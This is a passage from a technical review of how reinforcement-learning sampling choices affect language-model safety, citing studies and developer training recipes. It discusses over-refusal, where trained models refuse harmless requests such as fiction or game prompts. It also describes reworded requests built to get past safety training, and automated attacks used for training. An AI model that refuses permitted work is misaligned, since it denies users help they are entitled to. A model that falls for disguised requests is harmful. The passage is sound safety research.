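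Chen and colleagues compared their method, Beacon, with plain GRPO on four models. Their average safety error combines the rate of harmful responses on three benchmarks with the rate of unnecessary refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table gives percentages before training, after plain GRPO and after Beacon, in that order.

| Model | Average safety error | Unnecessary refusals on XSTest |
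|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 / 24.94 / 1.69 | 0.8 / 0.8 / 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 / 15.52 / 1.88 | 0.4 / 2.0 / 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 / 24.69 / 16.26 | 1.2 / 6.4 / 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10 / 16.12 / 6.27 | 0.4 / 25.6 / 0.4 |

Plain GRPO raised the average harmful response rate of only one model, Qwen3-4B. The whole increase came from StrongREJECT, where the rate rose from 8% to 32%, while the rates on the other two harm benchmarks fell by 6 to 9 points. Plain GRPO lowered the StrongREJECT rate for the other three models. So GRPO usually improves safety, even when many groups provide no training signal, but a lot of harmful behaviour remains.

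### What the remedy changed

Beacon and the other method both used eight rollouts per prompt. Beacon keeps the 75% of rollouts with the largest contrasts in advantage, and it trains directly on a supplied safe response to each harmful prompt. It also scores harmful and benign prompts differently, and penalises drift from the original model only on benign prompts.

The supplied responses explain only part of Beacon's gain over plain GRPO. On Qwen3-8B, the average error was 15.52% with plain GRPO, 4.68% with Beacon without those responses, and 1.88% with the full method. Graded scores from the reward model may also have contributed, because they can differ even when all eight responses are unsafe. The risk is that the least harmful of the eight then gets a positive advantage, so training makes that response more likely.

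Three other methods designed to repair vanishing advantages did not help. Their average errors on Qwen3-8B were between 16.1% and 16.5%, slightly worse than plain GRPO. ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes on safe responses without reinforcement learning, reached 4.5%. But it did worse than plain GRPO on the two DeepSeek models, so supplying safe responses is not always enough.

None of this shows whether more samples would have worked. For the disguised weapons request, which has a pass rate of 0.02, increasing the rollouts from eight to 64 would raise the chance of a mixed group from 15% to 73%. If half of the groups are entirely unsafe because of prompts like this one, adaptive allocation could recover much of the missing signal. If the pass rates are closer to one in 10,000, 64 rollouts would include a safe response less than 1% of the time. Measuring the pass rates of a few hundred of these prompts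 with 1,000 samples each would show which case applies.

### When the filter rejects whole batches

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tried DAPO's filter on a safety task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to label prompts as harmful or safe after reasoning about what the user wants, using 1,275 difficult prompts with human-written intents and labels. Their reward multiplied separate scores for format, label, length and stated intent, so a response with the wrong label always got zero.

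With this reward, many groups contained only zeros. The filter repeatedly rejected entire batches, the replacement samples used up the generation limit, and training ended early. The resulting classifier still did well, with an average F1 score of 0.824 across five benchmarks. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. GRPO without the filter scored 0.836 with the full reward and 0.818 with a reward for format and label only.

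The 95% confidence interval for the 0.818 result runs from 0.807 to 0.830, so DAPO's score is well within the range that ordinary GRPO could produce. Stopping early did little harm to the average F1 score, but that average doesn't show which prompts the filter rejected. An all-zero group can mean that the model called a harmful prompt safe all 16 times, an error that a safety classifier should unlearn. It can also mean that the label is wrong. The annotators agreed only moderately on these prompts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the discarded groups may not have been useful for training.

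How Ferrao and colleagues built the training set is evidence for adaptive selection. They ran a preliminary classifier over a large public dataset and kept the prompts it rated 35–65% likely to be harmful. In the original dataset, 70.1% of these prompts are labelled adversarial, meaning that someone had worded them to get around safety training. In this case, preferring uncertain prompts brought in disguised requests rather than excluding them. But it would have missed any request whose disguise worked perfectly, because the classifier would have been confident that the request was safe.

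### Writing the refusals that sampling doesn't find

The weapons request resembles the training prompts that Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues used in *CHASE* (2026). They first trained one model to reword harmful requests until Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered them. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 800 direct requests that it already refused and about 800 reworded ones that it had answered. The reward was zero for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, depending on how well the model explained its refusal and pointed to something constructive.

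Markasserithodi and colleagues report almost no learning signal for either set, because the model nearly always refused the direct requests and nearly always complied with the reworded ones. This is clearly right for the reworded requests, because every response scored exactly zero. It is less convincing for the direct requests, because refusals of different quality get different scores, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which turns even small differences into advantages of normal size.

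An adaptive rule that gave more rollouts to prompts with higher reward variance would therefore favour the direct requests, where the model is already safe and can only improve its manner, over the reworded ones, where it gives harmful answers every time. A developer could avoid this by allocating rollouts based on the refusal verdict and using the quality score only for training.

Even with this weak signal, GRPO raised the refusal rate on the reworded requests from 0% to 48%. Either some of those prompts produced an occasional refusal, or what the model learned from one prompt carried over to others. In both cases, a prompt can improve without many mixed groups of its own, which is encouraging.

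For the second stage, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled several responses to each reworded request at a high temperature, which makes the output more random, and kept the best refusal. If no sample was a refusal, another language model wrote one, so every reworded request had a refusal to train on, whatever its pass rate. They combined these refusals with the model's own refusals of direct requests and with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

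They tested the trained model with five attack methods that they had not used in training. The average harmfulness score of the responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell 43%, from 0.479 to 0.272. When they trained on requests from a single existing attack method instead of the ones their own model had found, the score fell only 29%. The search for failures thus helped by adding new kinds of prompts, which extra samples of the old prompts would not have done.

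For a very hard prompt, writing a refusal takes far less compute than sampling from the model until it refuses, but the written refusal may not resemble anything the model would produce on its own.

### Leaving out the prompts that always pass or always fail

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) filtered their prompts before reinforcement learning, removing every one that the model always passed or always failed. They justify this by proving that such prompts, which they call "mathematically redundant", contribute no policy gradient. They then trained the smaller models on 400 harmful prompts and 220 benign ones.

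The proof is correct for a single group but does not show that the prompt will never be useful. The filter can also be wrong about a prompt when the sample is small. If it used four responses per prompt, as in the GRPO training, it would remove a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 about two-thirds of the time, even though the model gives a harmful answer to that prompt one time in ten.

Pass rates also change during training. A model can start failing a safety prompt it used to pass every time, as happened with some fully solved mathematics problems in Kim and colleagues' GRPO run. Allocation by learning signal can correct for this, since a prompt whose refusals start to fail produces mixed groups again and so receives more samples. This works only if the developer keeps sampling the prompt, because failures on a prompt permanently removed from the pool would go undetected.

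Liu and colleagues did not test the filter itself, so their experiments do not show whether leaving out safe prompts makes a model forget its refusals. But safety training can weaken refusals that a model already had. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on SafeChain, a dataset of safe reasoning, its harmful response rate on StrongREJECT rose from 4% to 39%, and the rate for Qwen3-4B rose from 8% to 41%.

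*CHASE* reports a smaller example with rare prompts. Before training, the model refused 92% of a set of harmful requests translated into languages such as Zulu or Guarani. After training it refused 77%, which Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute to a slight weakening of safety across languages. On a second set of translated requests, however, refusals rose from 54% to 69%. These cases make forgetting plausible, but nobody has separated the causes of the lost refusals, and filtering out particular prompts was not one of them.

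Keeping some of the safe prompts is a reasonable precaution, and Markasserithodi and colleagues did so in their second stage to maintain the model's refusals of direct requests. A few samples per prompt can be enough. Suppose a developer has removed 100 similar prompts that the model always refused, and now draws two responses to each. If the refusal rate has dropped to 99%, there is an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure among the 200 responses. For a single prompt with two responses, the chance would be 2%. An allocation floor is therefore much better at detecting forgetting across a category than on an individual prompt.

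### Over-refusal

Giving harmful prompts more attention can also make a model refuse harmless requests. It may refuse a question about how to kill a computer process, for example, because "kill" often appears in dangerous requests. Liu and colleagues measured unnecessary refusals on three sets of harmless prompts broadly like this. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average refusal rate rose from 1.67% before training to 74.33% after plain GRPO. Over the same training, the share of harmful prompts on which the model avoided a harmful response rose from 46% to almost 100%.

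The problem was not visible in the reward, which rose quickly and levelled off near its maximum after about 100 steps, while the model refused more and more harmless requests. By then the learning signal was nearly gone, so a rule based only on this signal would have counted the training as finished.

Changing the set of prompts helped most. Liu and colleagues identified the words in each harmful prompt that most affected the refusal, and had GPT-4o write a harmless request containing the same words. They added these requests to the training pool with a reward for helpful answers. This change alone lowered the average rate of unnecessary refusals after GRPO from 74.33% to 28.67%. Category coverage made a large difference with few prompts, since only 220 of the 620 training prompts were benign.

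The other studies found the same trade-off:

- On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, plain GRPO raised unnecessary refusals on XSTest from 0.4% to 25.6%, as the table above shows.
- In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues added supplied safe responses to their rollout filter. Average safety error fell from 5.16% to 2.36%, but unnecessary refusals rose from 10.2% to 14.4%. Separate rewards and the penalty on benign prompts then brought them down to 1.2%.
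- The model trained with *CHASE* refused none of 100 ordinary requests, yet it answered only 44.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest. It answered 96% of those about the privacy of public figures and 8% of those set in games or fiction.

Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the last result by arguing that fictional framing is common in attempts to get around safety training, so refusing it is partly a strength. That may be sensible for some products, but it would make the model nearly useless to a novelist or a game designer. The result also shows that ordinary requests can be a poor proxy for benign requests near the boundary. A developer who had tested only the 100 ordinary requests would have concluded that the model never refuses unnecessarily.

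None of these experiments varied the number of samples per prompt, so they bear on allocation only indirectly. With a fixed sampling budget, most adaptive rules would most likely take the extra rollouts for harmful prompts from benign prompts that the model answers reliably. If the model then started refusing those benign prompts, they would regain some of their samples under the variance rule. The standard deviation of the verdict is 0.13 at a refusal rate of 1.67% and 0.44 at 74.33%, so a rise from the first rate to the second would multiply each prompt's samples by 3.4 relative to a prompt whose pass rate had not changed.

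This correction depends on the judge. If the judge scores only safety, a refusal of a harmless request counts as acceptable, so the group looks perfect and the prompt gets no more samples. Chen and colleagues therefore score each response to a benign prompt as the lower of its safety score and its average for safety, usefulness and honesty. A refusal that scores 1 for safety, 0 for usefulness and 0.8 for honesty then gets 0.6, while an answer that scores 0.9 on all three gets 0.9. The same reward is used to train the model to be helpful, and it lets the allocation rule identify prompts where the model is unhelpful.

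### Adaptive evaluation on JailbreakBench

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* that adaptive sampling does not always leave prompts out. They wanted to measure a model's safety with fewer samples, and did not train on the results. In one test, they took 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and estimated how many of them GPT-4o mini refuses more than 95% of the time.

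They treat each prompt as an arm of a bandit and keep a Beta distribution over its refusal rate. Let $\gamma_i$ be the current probability that prompt $i$ falls short of the 95% threshold. The number of prompts above the threshold then has variance

$$\sum_i \gamma_i(1-\gamma_i),$$

and the greedy version of their method gives the next sample to the prompt expected to reduce this sum the most. Unlike the greedy rule for ordinary bandits, which can abandon a good arm forever, this one counts an unsampled prompt as a source of uncertainty.

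The table shows how many of the 100 prompts the greedy method had sampled at least once. Uniform allocation has sampled all 100 by an average of one sample per prompt.

| Average samples per prompt | Prompts sampled at least once |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 100% |

The method moves to a new prompt after four refusals in a row because of its starting distribution. Kher and colleagues use a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, which favours refusal rates near 0 and 1. Under this distribution, the first sample of a prompt is expected to reduce the variance by 0.0193. After one refusal, the expected reduction from another sample of the same prompt rises to 0.0232, so the method stays with that prompt. The expected reduction is still 0.0207 after three refusals but falls to 0.0190 after four, just below the 0.0193 from a new prompt. If the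 model complies even once, further samples have little value because the prompt is already very unlikely to meet a 95% threshold.

The method samples every prompt at least once, but it samples the most dangerous ones only a few times. Kher and colleagues put a probability of 0.9 on at least one of the 100 prompts having a refusal rate below 2%. The first response to such a prompt would almost certainly be harmful, and the method would then not sample that prompt again for a long time. This is sensible for counting prompts above a threshold, since one harmful response is nearly enough to classify the prompt. But a developer using the method to generate training data would have no refusal for the prompt that most needs one.

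The threshold also determines how many samples the method saves. At 95%, it saved none compared with uniform allocation, because the model refused almost every prompt almost every time, and confirming this took many samples for nearly every prompt. At thresholds between 50% and 80%, a few refusals were enough to classify most prompts, and the greedy method needed 54–84% fewer samples than uniform allocation to reach the same accuracy. For severe harms, a developer would want a threshold well above 95%, where adaptive evaluation seems to help least.

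A training method could borrow the value that Kher and colleagues place on unsampled prompts, which guarantees coverage. It would also have to give older results less weight, as *CERO* does, because the model changes during training, whereas Kher and colleagues evaluate a fixed model.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares allocation rules on safety prompts under the same sampling budget and reports the results for each category. The four training studies either change the rewards, prompts or supplied responses along with the sampling, or test a filter without showing what it rejected. AdaBoN's tests on PKU-SafeRLHF varied the number of samples but measured only reward and involved no training.

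A direct test would start with a pool of several thousand prompts, labelled by category and severity. Some dangerous categories should have hundreds of prompts and others only five or ten, and each should be matched with benign prompts that use similar words. Before training, the developer would measure pass rates on part of the pool by sampling about 1,000 responses per prompt. This would distinguish hard prompts from ones the model rarely fails, without relying on the estimates that the allocation rules use.

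The developer would then train copies of the same model, each with a different allocation rule: uniform allocation, the variance rule, DAPO's filter, or the rule for finding at least one acceptable response. Each adaptive rule should run with and without an allocation floor. The budget must include pilot samples and discarded groups, or a filter that discards half of its rollouts would look better than it is. Everything else should stay the same, including the judge, the reward and the number of updates.

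Half of the runs should also have access to written refusals for prompts where sampling produces none. If the written refusals close the gap between the allocation rules, allocation matters less than the supply of safe responses. To test for forgetting, another set of runs would drop the prompts that the model always refuses at the start of training, while a matching set would keep sampling them at a low rate.

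During training, the developer would count the samples, mixed groups and usable responses in each category. After training, the developer would measure the pass rate on new prompts from each category as the main outcome, and report unnecessary refusals on the benign neighbours alongside it. An allocation rule neglects a category if it consistently does worse there than uniform allocation over several random seeds, even if its average across categories is better.

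The tests would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a category's pass rate from 0.6 to 0.5 at the 5% significance level, a test needs about 390 independent responses per model. To detect a rise in a rare failure from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 with the same reliability, it needs about 23,500. The GRPO training by Chen and colleagues generated 324,000 responses per model, so even the larger test would add only about 7% to the responses generated in such a run.

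## What developers disclose about their own allocation

Without a direct comparison of allocation rules on safety prompts, the best remaining evidence is what developers publish about their own training. This evidence is observational because technical reports record which prompts a developer sampled and dropped, but seldom how the model would have turned out with different choices.

The most detailed accounts concern models whose weights are public. NVIDIA describes its models in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and the Allen Institute for AI describes its own in *Olmo 3* (2025). *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes how JPMorganChase trained an open model from Google to write database queries.

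| Recipe | Samples per prompt | Does the number vary? | Prompts dropped | Safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kakkar and colleagues | 16 | No | Always or never solved, checked at every step | None |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 16 in reinforcement learning | Only for science examples: 4, or 16 for harder problems | Solved 8 times out of 8 (competitive coding) | About 135,000 supervised examples, part of the reinforcement learning mix, and a separate teacher model |
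| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 16 | No | Consistently solved; for tool-use examples, also never solved in 16 tries | Supervised examples and two reinforcement learning environments |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 16 | No | Always solved | Part of the reward model's training data |
| *Olmo 3* (7B, reasoning) | 8 to measure the pass rate | No | Pass rate above 62.5% | 4% of supervised examples, 6% of preference prompts, no category in reinforcement learning |

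### Fixed groups, filtered pools

None of these recipes describes allocating a batch's rollouts according to estimated variance or pass rate, as VIP and Knapsack RL do. NVIDIA also used 16 rollouts for each of 32 prompts in one environment when training a later model, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026). Developers instead adapt which prompts enter the pool, mostly by filtering on pass rate before training.

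The filters remove easy prompts more consistently than hard ones. *Olmo 3* removes a prompt if the model solves it in at least six of eight attempts. If the same filter were applied to safety prompts, the cleaning question (pass rate 0.999) would almost certainly be removed. Each of the Wolof overdose messages (0.6) would have a 32% chance of being removed, and the disguised weapons request (0.02) would stay. The model might still learn nothing from that request, because training also discards groups of responses that all receive the same reward.

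Developers disagree about prompts that the model never solves. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that drops them in most stages. NVIDIA treated them in opposite ways within one model, *Nemotron 3 Super*. For tool-use examples, it simulated each customer-service scenario 16 times and dropped scenarios in which the agent always failed or always succeeded. Like Pilot-Commit's removal of fully solved prompts, this would usually drop a scenario in which the agent rarely mishandles a customer's data. For safety, NVIDIA ran automated attacks on an early version of the model and collected the prompts that broke through most often. A filter that drops never-solved prompts would remove many of these hard prompts.

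Some prompts are excluded before any filtering by difficulty. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes limiting reinforcement learning to prompts whose answers a program can check, which excludes most questions about whether a reply to someone in distress was acceptable.

The filter can allocate samples adaptively. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes sampling a question up to $K$ times, but stopping early once the result is clear. If the filter requires only one success and $K$ is 16, a question with a pass rate of 0.5 takes two samples on average, and one with a pass rate of 0.02 takes about 14. The extra samples are used only to decide whether the harder question enters the pool.

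DeepSeek gives less numerical detail. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) refers to earlier papers for most of its reinforcement learning settings. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists "difficulty calibration" among its data steps and favours coding tasks that are complex or on which the model does poorly, but doesn't specify what pass rate counts as poor. DeepSeek also collects failures that its employees run into and rebuilds them as training environments. This could add rare cases that resampling would never find, provided an employee notices the failure.

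### The few comparisons

*Nemotron 3 Nano* reports a rare test of an allocation choice. NVIDIA kept each domain's share of every batch fixed and moved the target pass rate from high to low during training. A model trained on randomly sampled prompts with the same domain shares learned less from the harder tasks. When progress levelled off, NVIDIA measured the pass rates again with the improved model and built a new curriculum. Such a second measurement could detect forgetting if it included the prompts that the first filter had dropped.

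*QUBRIC* (2026) tests different thresholds for the filter. Its default keeps prompts with pass rates between 20% and 50%, and the resulting model scored 39.5 on the creative-writing part of ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. Keeping 10–30% gave 35.1, and 40–60% gave 37.1. On another benchmark, PLawBench, the 40–60% band did best. The hardest band, 10–30%, had only 3,500 prompts, compared with 8,000 for the default, so its lower chat scores could come from having less data.

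*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports no benefit from using more than one rollout per prompt in its final training stage, where specialised teacher models score each token (a word or part of a word) that the main model writes. NVIDIA used 1,024 prompts per batch with one rollout each. This method doesn't need a prompt's rollouts to include both successes and failures, because the teacher gives a signal even when the model always fails. Developers can then spread compute over more prompts, as Tang and colleagues' bound favours. But gains were smaller where the teacher's advantage depended on responses that the main model rarely produced.

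### UI-Mate's mixed budget

*UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent, describes an agent that operates desktop software. In each round of reinforcement learning, part of the task budget follows the mix of applications in the training pool, and the rest goes to weak domains (applications or groups of applications). Each chosen task gets one group of rollouts.

To find weak domains, the sampler looks at recent results. It considers only domains with enough valid attempts and few technical errors. If $\hat p_d$ is the success rate in domain $d$ and $\bar p$ is the rate across all the domains it considers, then $d$ is weak when

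$$\bar p - \hat p_d \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a minimum gap. The adaptive part of the budget switches on only when at least two domains have reliable estimates and at least one is weak. A cap limits how many extra tasks any domain can receive. When tasks have similar priority, the sampler prefers those that recently produced mixed groups. Any adaptive budget it can't use returns to base sampling.

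The description gives no values for the adaptive share, the gap or the cap, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a round has 100 tasks, 70 base and 30 adaptive, with a cap of 15 and a gap of 0.1.

| Domain | Share of pool | Recent successes | Tasks under base sampling alone | Tasks under the mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 50% | 350 of 500 | 50 | 42.5 |
| Web browser | 40% | 240 of 400 | 40 | 34 |
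| Email | 9% | 36 of 90 | 9 | 22.7 |
| Accounting | 1% | 1 of 10 | 1 | 0.9 |

Email is the only domain that qualifies as weak, so it gets 15 extra tasks, and the other 15 return to base sampling. Accounting has the worst success rate but too few attempts to qualify, so it ends up with slightly fewer tasks than before. The base share is an allocation floor that keeps accounting in the sample, but it doesn't give a rare domain the extra attempts needed to measure how weak it is.

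Tencent has good reason to be careful with limited evidence, because a faulty evaluator can cause a low success rate. An audit found that about 18% of evaluators that had passed an automatic consistency check still didn't match their instructions, most often because they were too strict. Without the cap, a domain with a few such evaluators could use up the whole adaptive budget.

Defining domains by application also hides some failures. If the agent deletes the wrong file once in 1,000 attempts, and these errors are spread across every application, no domain's success rate changes noticeably.

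Models trained with adaptive sampling, or with a method that assigns credit to individual steps, often reached similar performance in fewer than half as many updates, but adaptive sampling did not consistently raise final performance. Separately, rebalancing the training data by capability came with a gain of 15.5 percentage points on tasks that use several applications, though *UI-Mate* describes this evidence as correlational. The adaptive sampler can only redistribute attempts among tasks already in the pool, so it can't fill gaps in coverage.

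### How much ReToolSQL throws away

Kakkar and colleagues publish unusually concrete numbers on DAPO-style sampling. For each slot in a training batch, they draw 12 candidate prompts and generate 16 completions for each, and they keep only mixed groups. They therefore generate 192 completions for a slot that uses 16. With their 31-billion-parameter model, typically 1 to 15 of the 192 groups attempted per step were mixed, so they discarded at least 92% of the groups. Even with 12 candidates per slot, many slots stayed empty and contributed nothing to the update.

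The filter checks only whether the query returned the correct result. The full reward has six other components, such as choosing the right tables, and Kakkar and colleagues say these preserve some signal when the results in a group are all right or all wrong. But as they describe the procedure, the filter discards those groups before the other components can provide that signal.

The same design could keep training from correcting a safety failure. Suppose a developer added a penalty for exposing private records, and all 16 queries returned the correct result but one also exposed a patient's file. The penalty would give that query a lower reward than the others, but the filter would already have dropped the group because every result was correct. A developer should filter groups using the reward that includes the penalty.

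*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) shows one way to put harm into the main reward. A tool-use attempt normally scores the share $c$ of required criteria that it meets, less a term for prohibited content. If the agent causes a side effect that nobody requested, the score becomes

$$R = 0.25c - 0.25.$$

An agent that completes the whole task but also deletes an unrelated file scores 0 instead of 1. This scoring makes a single harmful attempt stand out in a group of successes, but it doesn't give the prompt more samples.

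For questions that the model failed 16 times out of 16, Kakkar and colleagues showed it the correct query instead of relying on more sampling, asked it to write reasoning that led there, and kept the results that ran correctly. Fine-tuning on these examples and the model's own correct answers to easier questions raised the share of test questions solved at least once in 16 tries from 76.9% to 81.3%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 77.2%. Combining the two reached 81.9% and gave the best single-try accuracy. These results support supplying answers where sampling finds none, as *CHASE* did with refusals, although a correct database query is much easier to verify than a good refusal.

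### What a safety quota protects

Several developers set aside data for safety. The supervised data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* has about 45,000 safety examples in English and 15,000 in each of six other languages. This balance keeps English from crowding out the other six, such as Italian, but has no effect on languages it leaves out, such as Wolof.

A quota also doesn't determine how samples are divided within the category. Suppose a developer reserves 1,600 rollouts for 100 safety prompts: 90 borderline requests with a pass rate of 0.5, five disguised weapons requests with a pass rate of 0.02, and five questions with a pass rate of 0.999. Uniform allocation gives each prompt 16 rollouts. The variance rule gives each borderline request about 17, each weapons request about five, and each of the remaining questions about one. The safety total is still 1,600, but the chance of finding a refusal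 for a given weapons request falls from 28% to about 10%.

The effect of a quota also depends on where in the process it applies. Suppose 5% of the sampled prompts concern safety, and 10% of their groups are mixed, compared with 50% for other prompts. If the developer keeps only mixed groups, safety makes up about 1% of the training batch. Fixing the safety share of samples in every batch, as NVIDIA does for its domains, doesn't solve this under GRPO, because the safety groups stay in the batch but still supply only about 1% of the mixed groups.

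Counting examples can mislead too. In the supervised data that Chang and colleagues used, mathematics and coding agents accounted for 18.8% of examples but 49.1% of the tokens the model trained on, because the responses were long. A category of short refusals would account for a smaller share of tokens than of examples. In *Olmo 3*, 62% of the supervised examples come from datasets that repeat prompts with different responses, but none of the safety datasets repeats prompts this way.

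A separate training run protects safety better than a quota does. NVIDIA found that as it added environments, each domain contributed fewer samples to a batch, which diluted its signal. It therefore trained more than ten specialised teachers for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, including one for resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents that an agent reads. The training data covers four kinds of attack and, within those, again favours hard prompts by keeping only attacks that succeeded against a smaller model.

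*Olmo 3* reuses the safety prompts from Tülu 3, the institute's 2024 recipe, in its supervised stage, so a situation missing from that collection is likely to stay missing. The reinforcement learning stage had no safety category, yet the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's safety score rose from 65.3 to 68.8 after 750 steps of that stage and to 83.6 after 2,300. Some of the general chat prompts may have involved risky requests, or gains from other training may have carried over to safety.

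*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), an outside evaluation of the 7-billion-parameter models, reports less encouraging results. The version without long reasoning gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of prompts in the AILuminate benchmark after supervised training and 9.8% after all stages. The reasoning version's rate rose from 13.8% to 15.3%. Preference training raised the unsafe rate in both versions, even though 6% of the reasoning version's preference prompts concerned safety. The stages differ in data and objectives, so these results can't show whether allocation was responsible.

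### What remains unpublished

These recipes don't show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google allocate samples for their closed models. Chang and colleagues complain that even accounts of open models often read more like system cards, which companies publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks, than like recipes others could reproduce. A developer that publishes no sampling numbers might use uniform allocation, a strict difficulty filter or large floors for rare harms, and the lack of numbers isn't evidence for any of them.

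Even open recipes mostly report the size of their safety data before filtering. To judge whether a rare danger was neglected, an outsider would need to know how many prompts, samples and mixed groups remained for each kind of harm after filtering. Developers could publish those counts without releasing any dangerous prompts.
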